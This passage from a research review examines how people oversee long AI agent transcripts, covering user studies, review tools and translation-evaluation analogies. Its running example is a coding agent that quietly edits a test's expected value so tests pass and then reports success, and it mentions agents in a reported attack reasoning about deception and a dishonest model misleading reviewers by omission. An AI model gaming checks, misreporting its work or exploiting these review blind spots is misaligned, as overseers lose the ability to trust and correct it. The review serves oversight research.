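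This evidence suggests letting transcript reviewers choose their own breaks but limiting the length of their working day. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also proposes rotating people between tasks, but doesn't test the idea.

### Planting known faults

Many airports insert fake images of weapons into baggage scans and tell screeners when they have found one. Airports do this mainly to train and monitor screeners, but Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. They had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. In another block, they added 50 displays with feedback, either scattered throughout or grouped together in the middle. Students found more real targets with either arrangement, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

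Later experiments suggested that planted targets work by making targets seem more common, and that they help mainly with real targets that resemble them. Planting examples of deleted files in transcripts might therefore do little to help reviewers notice altered tests.

Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people detect rare targets. Only short periods when targets were common and searchers received feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting known cases among the scans improved detection no more than having two people check each scan.

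Planting faults also takes reviewers' time. If one unit in 100 is faulty, raising the faulty share to 10% requires ten planted units for every 100 real ones. Those ten would add more than 17 hours of reading if each were 20 steps long, but less than an hour if each were a single step.

Changing the question might take less effort. In one experiment that Becker and colleagues describe, people chose the item that most resembled the target instead of saying whether a target was present. This removed the prevalence effect, but the effect returned when other researchers added a second question about whether the chosen item was a target. A reviewer could similarly name the most suspicious step in every unit and let someone else decide whether it is a fault. That might stop the reviewer from passing unit after unit out of habit, but the second person would have a long list of mostly sound steps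 to check.

### Fewer and better-timed requests

Removing irrelevant alerts may help a little. In a hospital study that Ancker and colleagues cite, pharmacists overrode 93% of alerts before the hospital removed the irrelevant ones and 86% afterwards. The drop doesn't necessarily mean that the pharmacists were paying more attention, because the remaining alerts were more relevant on average.

Agents can also ask less often by batching decisions. Some, such as Devin, ask the user to approve a plan instead of each step. But the user approves the plan before the agent has discovered much about the problem. In the billing run, the user would probably have approved a plan to "fix the bug and run the tests", with no mention of changing a test's expected value.

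Requests could also wait for a natural pause. Clinicians in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another purpose. The study was qualitative, so it didn't measure how many important alerts they missed, but their accounts fit with Boltz's finding that badly placed breaks harmed memory for a story.

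In the billing run, a question about the altered test could wait until step 200, when the agent has finished dealing with the failure but hasn't started its final checks. If the agent asks to delete a customer database, it has to interrupt the user immediately or wait until the user is ready.

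## What has been learned from people reviewing real agent runs?

Most of the evidence so far comes from people who reviewed something other than an agent's transcript. In a few recent studies, though, people checked the work of real language-model agents, and the results show directly what reviewers catch and miss. The tasks mostly involved browsing the web or filling in a spreadsheet, and the runs were far shorter than the invented billing run.

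### Checking the trace of a web agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check Magentic-UI, an agent that can use a web browser, run code and edit files. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

Magentic-UI writes a plan before it starts and groups the actions in its transcript under the items of that plan. When the user collapses an item, a summary replaces its actions. The divisions therefore follow what the agent expected to do, which may differ from what it did.

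In the first study, people ran three tasks at the same time and could step in whenever they liked. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent failed to find the price of a child's ticket and used an estimate. Only three people noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

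Nine participants found the text, screenshots or plans too wordy, repetitive or hard to connect with distinct pieces of work. Several looked mainly at the final answer and opened the trace only if something seemed wrong. Three had doubts about how the agent was working but chose not to check. One of them said "I'm just gonna trust it" after seeing that the agent wasn't using an aquarium's official website.

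### Shorter versions of the trace

The second study tested three shorter ways to present a finished run. The researchers made these summaries by hand, and participants decided whether the agent's answer was correct.

| Summary | What it contained | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The main actions in order, with boxes around repeated ones | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
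| Citation | A short text justifying the answer, with links to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | What the answer had to satisfy, and what the agent had assumed | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The flowchart most resembles a transcript divided into phases, and people caught the fewest wrong answers with it. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. A list of phases could mislead reviewers in the same way, because every phase can look sensible while a step inside one of them is wrong.

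The comparison is rough, though. Each summary came with its own three tasks, so the flowchart's tasks may have been harder. Each percentage for wrong answers is also based on only 23 verdicts.

Displays that moved away from the process also caused problems. Participants went back to the full trace eight times when they had the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citation. Some said the specification took the evidence out of context. Eight people ranked all the displays by how well each would help them check an answer. The full trace came first on average, although participants as a whole liked it least.

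### Faster and more confident, but no better at catching errors

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new interface that kept the full trace, including all text and screenshots, and added a specification in the form of a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The requirements were conditions the answer had to meet, each marked with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross. The assumptions were choices the agent had made without asking, such as pricing a museum membership with no guests. Clicking an entry scrolled to the relevant passage and screenshot, highlighted them, and hid the highlights for other entries.

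The checklist grouped evidence by question instead of by time. One entry can point to passages from opposite ends of a run, while a unit of consecutive steps would have to include everything between them. In the billing run, an entry such as "the tests still check for the right values" could link the note at step 52 to the edit at step 166, but only if someone had thought of that requirement first.

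Twelve new people each judged eight finished runs, four with the original display and four with the new one. Half of the runs ended in a wrong answer, and reviewers had a soft limit of five minutes per run. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages and averages.

| | Original display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
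| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time per verdict | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

With the new interface, reviewers' accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, a difference of two verdicts. Both additional correct verdicts were on answers that were right. Reviewers caught the same share of errors, 54%, with either interface.

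People caught errors about 40 seconds faster with the new interface, but with so few verdicts this could be due to chance. They were also more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. This harmful change was the only effect whose 95% confidence interval excluded zero, and it barely did.

### Why accuracy may not have moved

The checklist probably repeated some of the agent's mistakes. The researchers wrote it by hand but followed the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green tick even if the agent wrongly reported meeting it. They did this to imitate what an automatic system could produce from the trace. A reviewer who trusted those ticks would accept the wrong answer faster and with more confidence. A checklist made this way for the billing run would have the same weakness, since "all tests pass" would get a green tick at step 240.

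Reviewers also concentrated on things that were easy to check and missed errors elsewhere. Nine of the 12 checked parts such as the arithmetic, where a mistake would be obvious. They had more trouble judging what the agent hadn't done. All 12 felt on at least one task that the agent hadn't been thorough enough, but a trace is little help in finding a source the agent never opened. One participant said they could check particular facts but not whether the search was complete.

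Such a checklist may still help, because two features of the study could have hidden a benefit. Participants could use a web browser, and many did the task themselves, which would make the display matter less. There were also only 12 participants, and the confidence interval for accuracy ran from a moderate loss to a large gain. The study is still good evidence against judging a review tool by how confident its users feel.

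### When should an agent stop for a check?

Participants in the last two of these studies judged a run after it had finished. An agent could instead pause partway through and ask the user to confirm that everything is right so far. These pauses divide the run into units. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) presents a model for deciding where to put them.

In an initial observational study, eight people each supervised commercial agents on five tasks. They usually looked at the final result and, if it was wrong, went through the record from the beginning to find the first bad step. They then told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest.

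The model adds up the time this takes. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step *i*, and the agent will next stop after step *j*. In a simplified form, where every step has the same costs, the expected time to finish the task is:

T(i, j) = C + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [D × (m − i) + K + R × (j − m + 1) + V(m − 1)]

C is the time to confirm that all is well, D the time to inspect one step, K the time to explain a correction, and R the time the agent needs to redo a step. V(j) is the shortest expected time to finish from step *j*. The sum runs over every step *m* where the first error could be. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of no error in a unit is *p* raised to the number of steps in it. A program works backwards from the end of the task to find the stopping points that minimize the total expected time.

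For example, suppose the user last checked after step 4 and the agent goes wrong at step 6. If the next check comes after step 12, the user inspects two steps and the agent redoes seven. If it comes after step 8, the user still inspects two steps but the agent redoes only three, which saves 40 seconds at ten seconds a step, minus the time for any extra checks.

### What happened when agents paused

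Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images or played a cooking game. The tasks had 8 to 16 steps, with scripted errors taken from real agents. Each person did every type of task twice, once with the model's pauses and once with a single check at the end. The two versions of each task had different content but had the error in the same place.

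Pauses cut the average task time by 13.54%, from 265 seconds to 229. They shortened tasks by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but lengthened them by 4.5% when it came late. Thirty-nine people preferred the pauses, and seven preferred a single check at the end.

Most of that saving wouldn't apply to someone reading a finished transcript. The agent's work took up 78% of the total time, and the pauses helped largely because the agent had less to redo. The time people spent on each confirmation is more relevant. It fell by 38% because they had to think about only the latest few steps, but they made more confirmations and spent more time on them in total.

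The model also assumes that a check always works, so once the user approves a step, it treats every earlier step as correct. This is too optimistic even for short tasks, since people in the pilot study missed an error in five of 40 trials. It would be a serious mistake in the billing run, because a user who stopped the agent at step 200 would see passing tests and approve them, and the model would then treat the edit at step 166 as correct.

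The experiment measured time and preference, so it doesn't show that people catch more errors when they check more often. It also compared the model's pauses with a single check at the end, not with the same number of pauses in other places. People might have saved as much time with pauses at regular intervals.

### Bundling actions in a spreadsheet

Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, divided the agent's work according to what it changes. They began with a prototype that made a spreadsheet agent pause after each small piece of work. The eight people who tried it liked following the agent's progress, but they found that very small pieces were wordy and interrupted their work, and that pieces combining too many operations were hard to understand and check.

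The finished system, Pista, pauses when the agent changes data or the logic of a calculation, for example by writing a formula. It also pauses when the agent makes a decision that affects later work, such as building a pivot table instead of using formulas. Pista groups all the smaller operations needed for each change or decision into one unit. If a formula fills 500 cells, the user sees the formula and an explanation of it instead of 500 highlighted cells.

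Sixteen people then did two spreadsheet tasks, one with Pista and one with a basic version of the same agent that made all its changes at once and summarized them. Each task had five requirements.

| | Basic agent | Pista |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requirements met | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Problems detected per session | 1.75 | 2.12 |
| Points made when explaining the agent's work | 2.94 | 4.38 |

Only the last difference was statistically significant (p = 0.015). People who had followed the work piece by piece could say more about what the agent did and why, but their spreadsheets were hardly any better. The count of problems includes those the software pointed out, and the paper doesn't give the total number of problems, so the count doesn't show what share of them people found. Sabouri and colleagues also report that people wrote fewer instructions with Pista, but give two different averages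 for it (3.18 and 2.19, against 4.00 for the basic agent).

Pista also let people ask questions, correct a single unit and try out alternatives, so the experiment can't separate the effect of Pista's boundaries from the effect of these features. Fourteen participants said the agent's reasoning was easier to see. One said that they felt less need to be thorough because they trusted Pista more, which resembles the rise in confidence with the Magentic-UI checklist. An agent that pauses at every change could also lead people to approve out of habit, as Anthropic found with permission prompts.

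Pista's rule would suit part of the billing run. The edit at step 166 changes a file, so the agent would pause for it separately, and the reading and test runs around it would be grouped into larger bundles. The note at step 52 changes nothing, so the agent probably wouldn't pause there, and the reviewer would see the edit clearly but not the reason for rejecting it.

### Labelling every step against a subgoal

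People can also judge each step by whether it helps complete a particular subgoal. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people do this for agents that operate a Linux desktop with mouse and keyboard. The collection's 305 tasks average 9.2 subgoals and 55 steps each, or about six steps per subgoal.

A language model drafted the subgoals, and people corrected them before the labelling began. In a task to add a closing slide to a presentation, for example, the subgoals are to open the file, create the slide, change its title and save the result under a new name. For every step, an annotator answered four questions in order:

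1. Which subgoal is the agent working on?
2. Is that subgoal possible in this environment?
3. Did this step make observable progress towards it?
4. Did this step complete it?

A reviewer labelled the same run without seeing the annotator's labels. Wang and colleagues had originally asked reviewers only to comment on the annotator's work, but reviewers were good at pointing out particular faults and found it hard to give complete feedback on such long tasks. Under the new procedure, the software showed where the two sets of labels differed, and the reviewer sent the work back if the labels differed on more than 5% of steps.

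Agreement before any discussion was very high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.987 for the subgoal, 0.940 for completion, 0.869 for progress and 0.847 for whether the subgoal was possible. The last two are understandably lower because they can be ambiguous. A step that adds a feature along with a bug could count as progress or not, and an agent that can't find a menu option may be looking for something that doesn't exist or may not have opened the right menu yet.

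A boundary falls wherever the subgoal changes, so the first figure also reflects agreement on boundaries. The agents attempted about seven subgoals per run, so each run had about six boundaries. If two people had placed each boundary one step apart, they would have disagreed about one step in nine. A kappa of 0.987 means they disagreed about only a small fraction of that many steps. This agreement is much higher than the moderate agreement on general phase labels in the longer coding runs of *TRAJDEBUG*.

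However, the setup made it much easier for the annotators to agree. Both worked from the same list of subgoals, so their agreement doesn't show that they would have chosen the same list themselves. The guidelines also allowed a step to belong only to the previous step's subgoal or the next subgoal, and the researchers left out tasks whose subgoals didn't depend on one another. Coding agents often go back to earlier work. If the agent in the billing run returned to patching after the failed test, an annotator following these guidelines couldn't label that step as patching.

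The work was also slow. Annotators spent 5 to 20 hours on a task, and the whole collection took more than 5,000 hours. That is about 18 minutes for each of the roughly 16,800 steps, a figure that probably includes the reviewers' time. At the same rate, annotating the 240 steps of the billing run would take more than 70 hours, over three times as long as reading them.

A model could do part of this work. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the human labels 94.1% of the time when judging whether a subgoal was completed, close to the 95.6% for a second person. It was much worse at recognizing progress, scoring 74.7 against 94.1 for people on a measure where 100 is perfect. Someone preparing a transcript might therefore let a model find where subgoals end but not rely on it to decide which steps in between were useful.

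Even perfect labels of this kind could miss the fault in the billing run. If one subgoal is to make the tests pass, the edit at step 166 both advances and completes that subgoal. An annotator would catch the edit only if the subgoals also ruled out changing a correct test.

### How review tools choose what people see

Few organizations can afford to have people label every step, so review tools use models or simple programs to select or summarize parts of a transcript. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) built one such tool, Inspect Scout, with Meridian Labs and describes it in *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*. The tool runs "scanners", small programs that each look for one thing, such as a refusal, a sign that the model has detected that it is being tested, or an attempt to use a tool that isn't available.

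A scanner's designer chooses which parts of the transcript it examines, such as only the user's messages or only the tool calls. A reviewer would therefore see an edit to a test only if someone had built a scanner that could detect it. UK AISI recommends reading some transcripts by hand before designing a scanner, then checking a sample of its results against human labels, with several annotators if the question is subjective. This check measures the scanner's accuracy, not how well people judge a run from its results.

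*Transect*, which Pilditch and colleagues built on Inspect Scout, gives the reviewer a timeline of the whole run. It shows phases, token use, messages from people and the work of sub-agents side by side, with links back to the transcript. In the research run they analysed, a model labelled each output five times, reading it with up to three outputs on either side. All five labels matched for about 82% of the outputs. They point out that a model can give the same wrong label every time, and they had no expert labels to compare with.

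Reviewers could miss important details if they don't know about some of Transect's settings. Its standard method for finding phases gives the model at most 300 characters from each message and 300 from the agent's reasoning, plus the names of the tools used. In the billing run, the model's input might include the fact that the agent edited a file at step 166 but not the altered value. A model also writes each phase's headline and summary, and agreement on the labels doesn't show that this text is accurate. When a task has several attempts and the user doesn't choose one, Transect picks the earliest successful attempt, if there is one.

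Docent leaves more of the choice to the reviewer. Pilditch and colleagues describe it as a tool in which language-model assistants help people explore transcripts interactively. A reviewer can easily follow up a suspicion, but one who doesn't think to ask about the tests in the billing run may miss step 166.

*From Scores to Process Evidence*, the abstract of a keynote talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes Automated Information Triage, in which experts first decide what the test is meant to show, what counts as success and which milestones matter. Scanners and model judges then pick out key decision points, write an account of the run and link both to the original evidence. The abstract lists as open questions whether these signals are valid and where helping a reviewer ends and automated judgement begins.

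None of these descriptions includes data on how accurately people judge runs with the tool. The results with Magentic-UI are a good reason to measure this accuracy, because linking a summary to its evidence made reviewers more confident but did not help them catch more errors.

### Reading about 1,200 agents at once

The investigation of the attack on Hugging Face relied even more on selection by models. METR reports that about 1,200 agents took part over seven days in July 2026.

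In a post archived by The Code, one of the investigators writes that they mapped out the overall story and formed a fairly good general picture of the agents' reasoning on certain topics, such as why agents helped one another, whether they knew their actions were unwanted, and how they thought about deception. Passages about one of these topics could come from many different runs, so collecting evidence this way is more like the checklist for Magentic-UI than like dividing each transcript into consecutive units.

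This was possible partly because, as the same post mentions, the investigators had no strong reason to think the AIs helping them would try to sabotage the work. If a reviewer relies on a dishonest model to choose passages, the model could mislead the reviewer without lying, by leaving out the important ones.

### Has anyone compared different cuts of the same transcript?

As of 6 December 2026, none of these studies had given human reviewers the same agent transcripts divided in different ways. Zhou and colleagues came closest, with an experiment in which people checked similar tasks either in several parts or all at once. But the agent was still working, so the number of checks also affected how much it had to redo. The researchers also didn't test the same number of checks at different positions.

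None of these studies had people judge the same runs divided in different ways. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used the same runs with both displays in their third study, but the underlying trace had the same divisions each time. In their second study, each summary came with different tasks. Sabouri and colleagues compared a divided run with an undivided one, and every annotator for *OSWorld-Pro* worked one step at a time. Wei compared two ways of dividing the same coding runs, at the agent's declared hypotheses and at equal lengths, but a model judged the resulting units.

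## What does dividing a transcript hide, and how can it be recovered?

Suppose three careful people each review one step of the invented billing run. The first sees only step 52, a note that a test's expected value is correct. The second sees only step 166, an edit to an expected value after a failure. The third sees only step 240, an accurate report that all tests pass. All three approve, and none misjudged the evidence they had, but the run is still unacceptable.

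### Why separate verdicts don't add up

Neither better reviewers nor a better way of combining their verdicts would solve this problem. A second run could differ only at step 52, where the agent correctly notes that the expected value is out of date. The edit at step 166 would then be a proper correction. A reviewer who sees only step 52 would approve it in either run, and step 166 looks the same in both. The two runs therefore get the same list of approvals, although only one is sound. Any rule that uses only that list, such as taking the average or the lowest score, gives both runs the same overall verdict.

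The billing run's fault is a contradiction between two steps, but a fault can also build up slowly. Suppose the user asked for a small fix, and the agent changes two more files every 20 steps. A reviewer who compares each unit with the one before sees only two more files each time, but by step 240 the agent has changed 24. The reviewer would notice this drift only by comparing the work with the original request.

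Omissions are even harder to catch. The report at step 240 doesn't mention the altered test, and the agent may never have tried the repaired software on a real invoice. Someone reviewing a single unit can't count a missing check as a fault, because the agent could have done it in another unit. If every reviewer reasons this way, nobody reports the missing check.

These faults need different remedies. A reviewer who is looking at step 166 and learns about step 52 can mark the edit as wrong. Drift and omissions often have no single step to mark, so the review also needs to include a question about the whole run. Research on translation supports this distinction.

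### Translations judged by sentence and by document

Translation researchers have tested what people miss when they judge a text in pieces. The texts were much shorter than an agent's transcript, but the raters were professionals who judged the same kind of material both whole and in pieces.

*Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) reported that a machine had matched human translators. It defined parity as no statistically significant difference in quality scores, and its raters scored single sentences. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) had professional translators choose between the same human and machine translations, judging either a single sentence or a whole article. The articles averaged about eight sentences.

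| Question | What raters saw | Preferred human | Preferred machine | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which conveys the meaning better? | Sentence | 41% | 50% | 9% |
| Which conveys the meaning better? | Article | 52% | 37% | 11% |
| Which is better English? | Sentence | 51% | 32% | 17% |
| Which is better English? | Article | 50% | 22% | 29% |

When raters compared translations for meaning, the machine's small lead on single sentences could easily have been due to chance, but the preference for human translations of whole articles was statistically significant (p < 0.05). Raters probably found problems in the articles that single sentences didn't reveal. An article pools several sentences, which might make the result clearer, but pooling should strengthen the machine's small lead rather than reverse it.

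One six-sentence article was about a phone app. The human translator called it "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine translation used "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A rater who sees only one sentence can't tell that the name changes. The percentages are uncertain, though, because agreement between raters was low (a kappa of 0.13 to 0.32) and each question had few raters, four for articles and two for sentences.

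Castilho (2021), in *Towards Document-Level Human MT Evaluation*, followed individual sentences to see how evaluators miss such faults. Eight professional translators judged Portuguese machine translations of 513 English sentences from 14 documents. They judged some sentences alone and others with the whole document open, and also gave each open document a single score.

One document was a speech by Michelle Obama that includes the sentence "Thank you so much". A woman says "obrigada" in Portuguese, but the machine translation used "obrigado", the masculine form. Translators who saw the sentence alone all rated it as perfect, although one pointed out that the right form depended on context. Those who had the document open could find the error, but one still failed to take the whole context into account. The nearest earlier sentence that clearly shows the speaker is female is 79 sentences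 back. The edit at step 166 also looks fine by itself, and the evidence against it is 114 steps earlier.

Castilho says such misjudgements are extremely common when people see isolated sentences, but supports this with worked examples and gives no rate. The study does measure agreement, and the table shows Krippendorff's alpha for two sets of documents.

| Judgement | Isolated sentences | Sentences with document open | One score per document |
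|---|---|---|---|
| How much meaning survived, first set | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| How much meaning survived, second set | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Which of two translations is better, first set | 0.45 | 0.39 | −0.13 |
| Which of two translations is better, second set | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.19 |

Translators agreed about equally well on individual sentences whether or not they could see the rest of the document, but much less on the document as a whole. Castilho suspects that some of the agreement on isolated sentences comes from everyone accepting a fluent translation that might be right. Reviewers of small transcript units could also agree closely because none of them can see the problem, so high agreement is weak evidence that the units are a good size.

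The low agreement on whole documents shows that a single overall score is a poor alternative. One translator found it hard to weigh some excellent sentences against a few mistranslated key words. Giving an overall score also seems to be tiring. Castilho (2021), in *Document-Level Machine Translation Evaluation Project*, asked translators to rate tasks from 1 (very tiring) to 6 (not at all tiring). In the first phase, with five participants, judging full texts scored 1.8 and judging single sentences scored 3.2. In the second phase, with eight participants, judging sentences with the full text open scored 4.62, compared with 3.75 for isolated sentences. The samples were small, but the tiring part seems to have been giving a single verdict on the whole text.

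### Why showing everything may not be enough

A newer and much larger experiment shows that people can see a whole document and still give scores that don't reflect its faults. Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026), in *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, collected 18,420 judgements of English-to-Korean translations from ten professional translators. Some documents came from a single translation system. Others combined segments from several, so terms, names and formality could change between segments. The translators saw whole documents but scored each segment separately.

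The mixed documents scored 86.9 out of 100 on average and the coherent ones 86.1. Translators marked almost the same number of errors in each (2.37 and 2.31 per segment). But when three raters had to say which passage in each of 102 matched pairs was the work of one consistent translator, they chose the coherent one 87.3% of the time. Kim and colleagues conclude that people can perceive the inconsistency but that the scoring form had no place to record it.

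The comparison was an easier task because raters knew what to look for and had two passages side by side, so it doesn't show that the translators noticed the inconsistency while scoring. The experiment also covered only one language pair and one kind of fault. Still, it's a strong reason not to assume that a per-unit form will capture faults that don't belong to any one unit.

Castilho's translators could record the wrong "thank you" because the error was in one sentence, even though the evidence for it was elsewhere. A reviewer could record the edit at step 166 in the same way. For drift and omissions, the form also needs questions about the whole run, such as whether the agent went beyond the request or skipped a necessary check.

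### Overlapping windows

The simplest way to give a reviewer more context is to let neighboring units share some steps. If each window has 40 steps and starts 20 steps after the previous one, the billing run has 11 windows, covering steps 1–40, 21–60, and so on up to 201–240. Any two steps up to 20 apart appear together in at least one window. In general, the overlap is the largest distance at which two steps are certain to share a window.

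The reviewer has to read 440 steps instead of 240, which raises the reading time from about 20 hours to about 37. For a long run, windows of *n* steps that overlap by *o* steps multiply the reading time by roughly *n* / (*n* − *o*).

A short overlap may supply most of the context that people need. In an earlier study that Castilho describes, about a third of 300 sentences needed outside context, and 23% of those needed more than the two previous sentences. Two sentences of overlap would have left only about 8% of all sentences without enough context. Transcripts may have more distant connections, because an agent can act on something it read hours earlier.

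The overlap would have to be 114 steps to guarantee that steps 52 and 166 share a window. A shorter overlap would keep the error trace at step 163 with the edit but still leave out the note.

Overlap also produces two verdicts on the same step. The edit appears in the windows covering steps 141–180 and 161–200, and a reviewer might approve it in one and flag it in the other. Someone then has to settle the conflict. If the reviewer flags it both times, a simple tally will count the fault twice.

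### A running summary

A summary can carry information further than an overlap can. STITCH, the method for choosing training data in *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs*, passes a summary called a "sliding memory" from each unit to the next. The model judge starts with an empty memory and writes a new one after describing and scoring the subtasks in each unit. A final stage judges the whole run from those descriptions and scores, without the full transcript.

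A person could work the same way. Reading a 200-word memory takes less than a minute per unit. Writing one might take five minutes, which would add about an hour to the review of the billing run if it were divided into twelve 20-step units.

The greater risk is that a detail is lost between units. Step 52 is in the third unit and step 166 is in the ninth, so six successive memories have to keep the note. If each has a 90% chance of keeping it, the chance that it reaches the ninth unit is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. At 80%, it is about 26%. These probabilities are invented, but a good summarizer would drop a routine remark that a value is correct, because nothing in the third unit suggests that it will matter.

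The final stage of STITCH could still recover the note, because it receives the descriptions from the third unit directly, after only one round of summarizing. But the description covering the note would have to say that the agent confirmed the expected value, since "Inspected the tests" would be accurate but too vague to help.

A mistake in the memory could do more harm than a gap. If the memory contains a false claim that some tests have outdated values, the next reviewer will see the edit at step 166 as planned work. The error may carry over into each new memory, and a reviewer who has only the memory can't tell it from a fact. Every statement in the memory should therefore include the number of the step it comes from. The reviewer could check one step in about five minutes, whereas checking a reference to a 20-step unit would take an hour and three quarters.

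### Summaries of summaries

Summaries can also form a hierarchy. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarize short sections of a novel, then summarize those summaries, until it had one summary of the whole book. People judged the model's work quickly without reading the entire book, which makes the project an early example of supervising a task too long for people to check in full. The summaries were sensible but matched the quality of human-written ones for only about 5% of the books. Current models are far stronger, so that figure is weak evidence of how well they would summarize a transcript.

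This method could save a reviewer more time than any other. If each of the twelve units of the billing run had a 200-word summary, the reviewer could read all twelve in about ten minutes. A program could then merge the summaries in groups of four and merge the three results into one, so a detail would have to be kept at three levels to appear in the final summary. With the same 90% chance at each level, the note from step 52 would appear there 73% of the time. The chance is probably lower at the higher levels, where each summary has to cover more of the run in the same space.

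A hierarchy also has a weakness that better writing can't remove. Someone who hasn't read the original transcript can check a high-level summary only against the summaries beneath it. If the lowest summary leaves out the note, every summary above it can be faithful to its sources and still lack the decisive fact. A high average rating for the summaries wouldn't rule this out, because one missing sentence hardly affects it.

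The reviewer can estimate how much the summaries omit by reading a few units in full, but this is a poor way to find a particular fault. A reviewer who picks two of the twelve units at random has a 1 in 66 chance of getting the two that contain steps 52 and 166.

### Keeping the full record open

Another approach is to divide the judging but not the evidence. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *ROSS*, did this with a model reviewer that chose which parts of an agent's successful runs were worth using for training. The reviewer judged a limited group of steps at a time, with the complete transcript available as evidence. Several of its instructions would also suit a human reviewer:

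- Later success doesn't erase an earlier error.
- A reasonable test that fails isn't necessarily a mistake.
- The reviewer records a missing action separately, because it has no text to mark.
- If the evidence doesn't settle a point, the reviewer marks it as uncertain.

The reviewer also can't use one of the agent's assertions as evidence for another. In the billing run, the note at step 52 is itself an assertion, so a careful reviewer should check what the agent based the note on, such as the billing rules it had just read, before rejecting the edit.

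For each error it finds, the model reviewer has to quote the transcript exactly, and a program checks that the quotation is there. The same check would catch an invented quotation in a summary but not an omission, because a missing detail leaves no quotation to check.

Training on the parts that the reviewer kept raised a model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 64.2% to 68.4%. Training on everything the agent wrote in successful runs raised it only to 65.2%. The selection evidently helped training, but the scores don't measure what share of the faults the reviewer found.

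People probably take longer to review a record when the whole of it is open to them. *On User Interfaces for Large-Scale Document-Level Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Outputs* (Grundkiewicz, Junczys-Dowmunt and colleagues, 2021) compared two annual translation campaigns. In 2019, raters saw segments in order, one at a time, and couldn't go back. In 2020, they had the whole document on the screen. The average time for 200 segments rose from 66 minutes to 111, or 68%. The increase was 37% for documents with fewer than 10 segments and 74% for those with more than 20, which suggests that the added time may be large for long transcripts.

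Raters agreed somewhat more on their scores for whole documents in 2020 (a kappa of 0.33, up from 0.28) but less on their averaged segment scores (0.39, down from 0.43). Raters could revise earlier scores but changed only 1.9% of them. The texts, translation systems and some of the languages also differed between the years, so the screen may not explain all of these changes.

Kim and colleagues found that translators took 61 seconds per segment with the document and 76 seconds when they saw the segment in isolation. The 2019 raters, by contrast, had just read the preceding text. Context may save time when people would otherwise have to guess, but add time if they already have some of it and can look for more.

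If reviewers can open the whole record, a manager might also wrongly assume that they have compared distant steps. One of Castilho's translators overlooked the context even with the document open. If several people share a run, each may also leave the comparison to someone else. One solution is to make whoever judges the later step responsible for contradictions with earlier ones. But if twelve people each read the whole billing run first, it would take them 240 hours in total.

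### Links to earlier steps

Links between related steps save a reviewer from searching the whole record. A program could note which files and values each step reads or changes, then link each change to the earlier steps that read or changed the same file or value. The edit at step 166 would then link to the error trace at step 163 and, if the agent had the test file open at the time, to the note at step 52. The screen should show these steps together, since Newtson's viewers learned more from three moments at once than from separate pairs.

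Three linked steps would take about 15 minutes to read. If the agent had opened the test file 30 times, following every link would take two and a half hours. The program could list steps where the agent reached a conclusion before steps where it only opened the file, but a poor ranking would put the link that matters far down the list.

A missing link is more dangerous than an unnecessary one. If the agent worked out the expected value from a pricing document and never named the test file, a program that matches file names would find no connection. A model that looks for connections in meaning could also miss some. The reviewer might then assume that no earlier step mattered, and search less than they would have without any links. In the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a checklist linked to evidence did not help people catch more errors, and it made them more confident in the wrong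 answers they accepted.

Links between steps can't reveal a step that never happened. To find missing steps, someone has to list what careful work on the user's request would include and link each item to the steps that did it. An item with no link may be an omission, and a change linked to no item may be drift from the request. In the billing run, though, a program or a hurried reviewer could link the altered test to "fix the bug", so someone still has to read both the item and the step linked to it.

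## How can two ways of dividing a transcript be compared fairly?

Someone choosing between two ways of dividing transcripts can measure how closely each one's boundaries match those that people mark, or count the faults that people catch when reviewing the divided runs. Comparing boundaries takes less work, because one set of human marks can score any number of methods. But transcripts are divided to help people judge them, and a method can match the human boundaries closely without helping reviewers do that.

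### Scoring the boundaries

The most familiar measure is F1. Precision is the share of a method's boundaries that people also marked, and recall is the share of people's boundaries that the method found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

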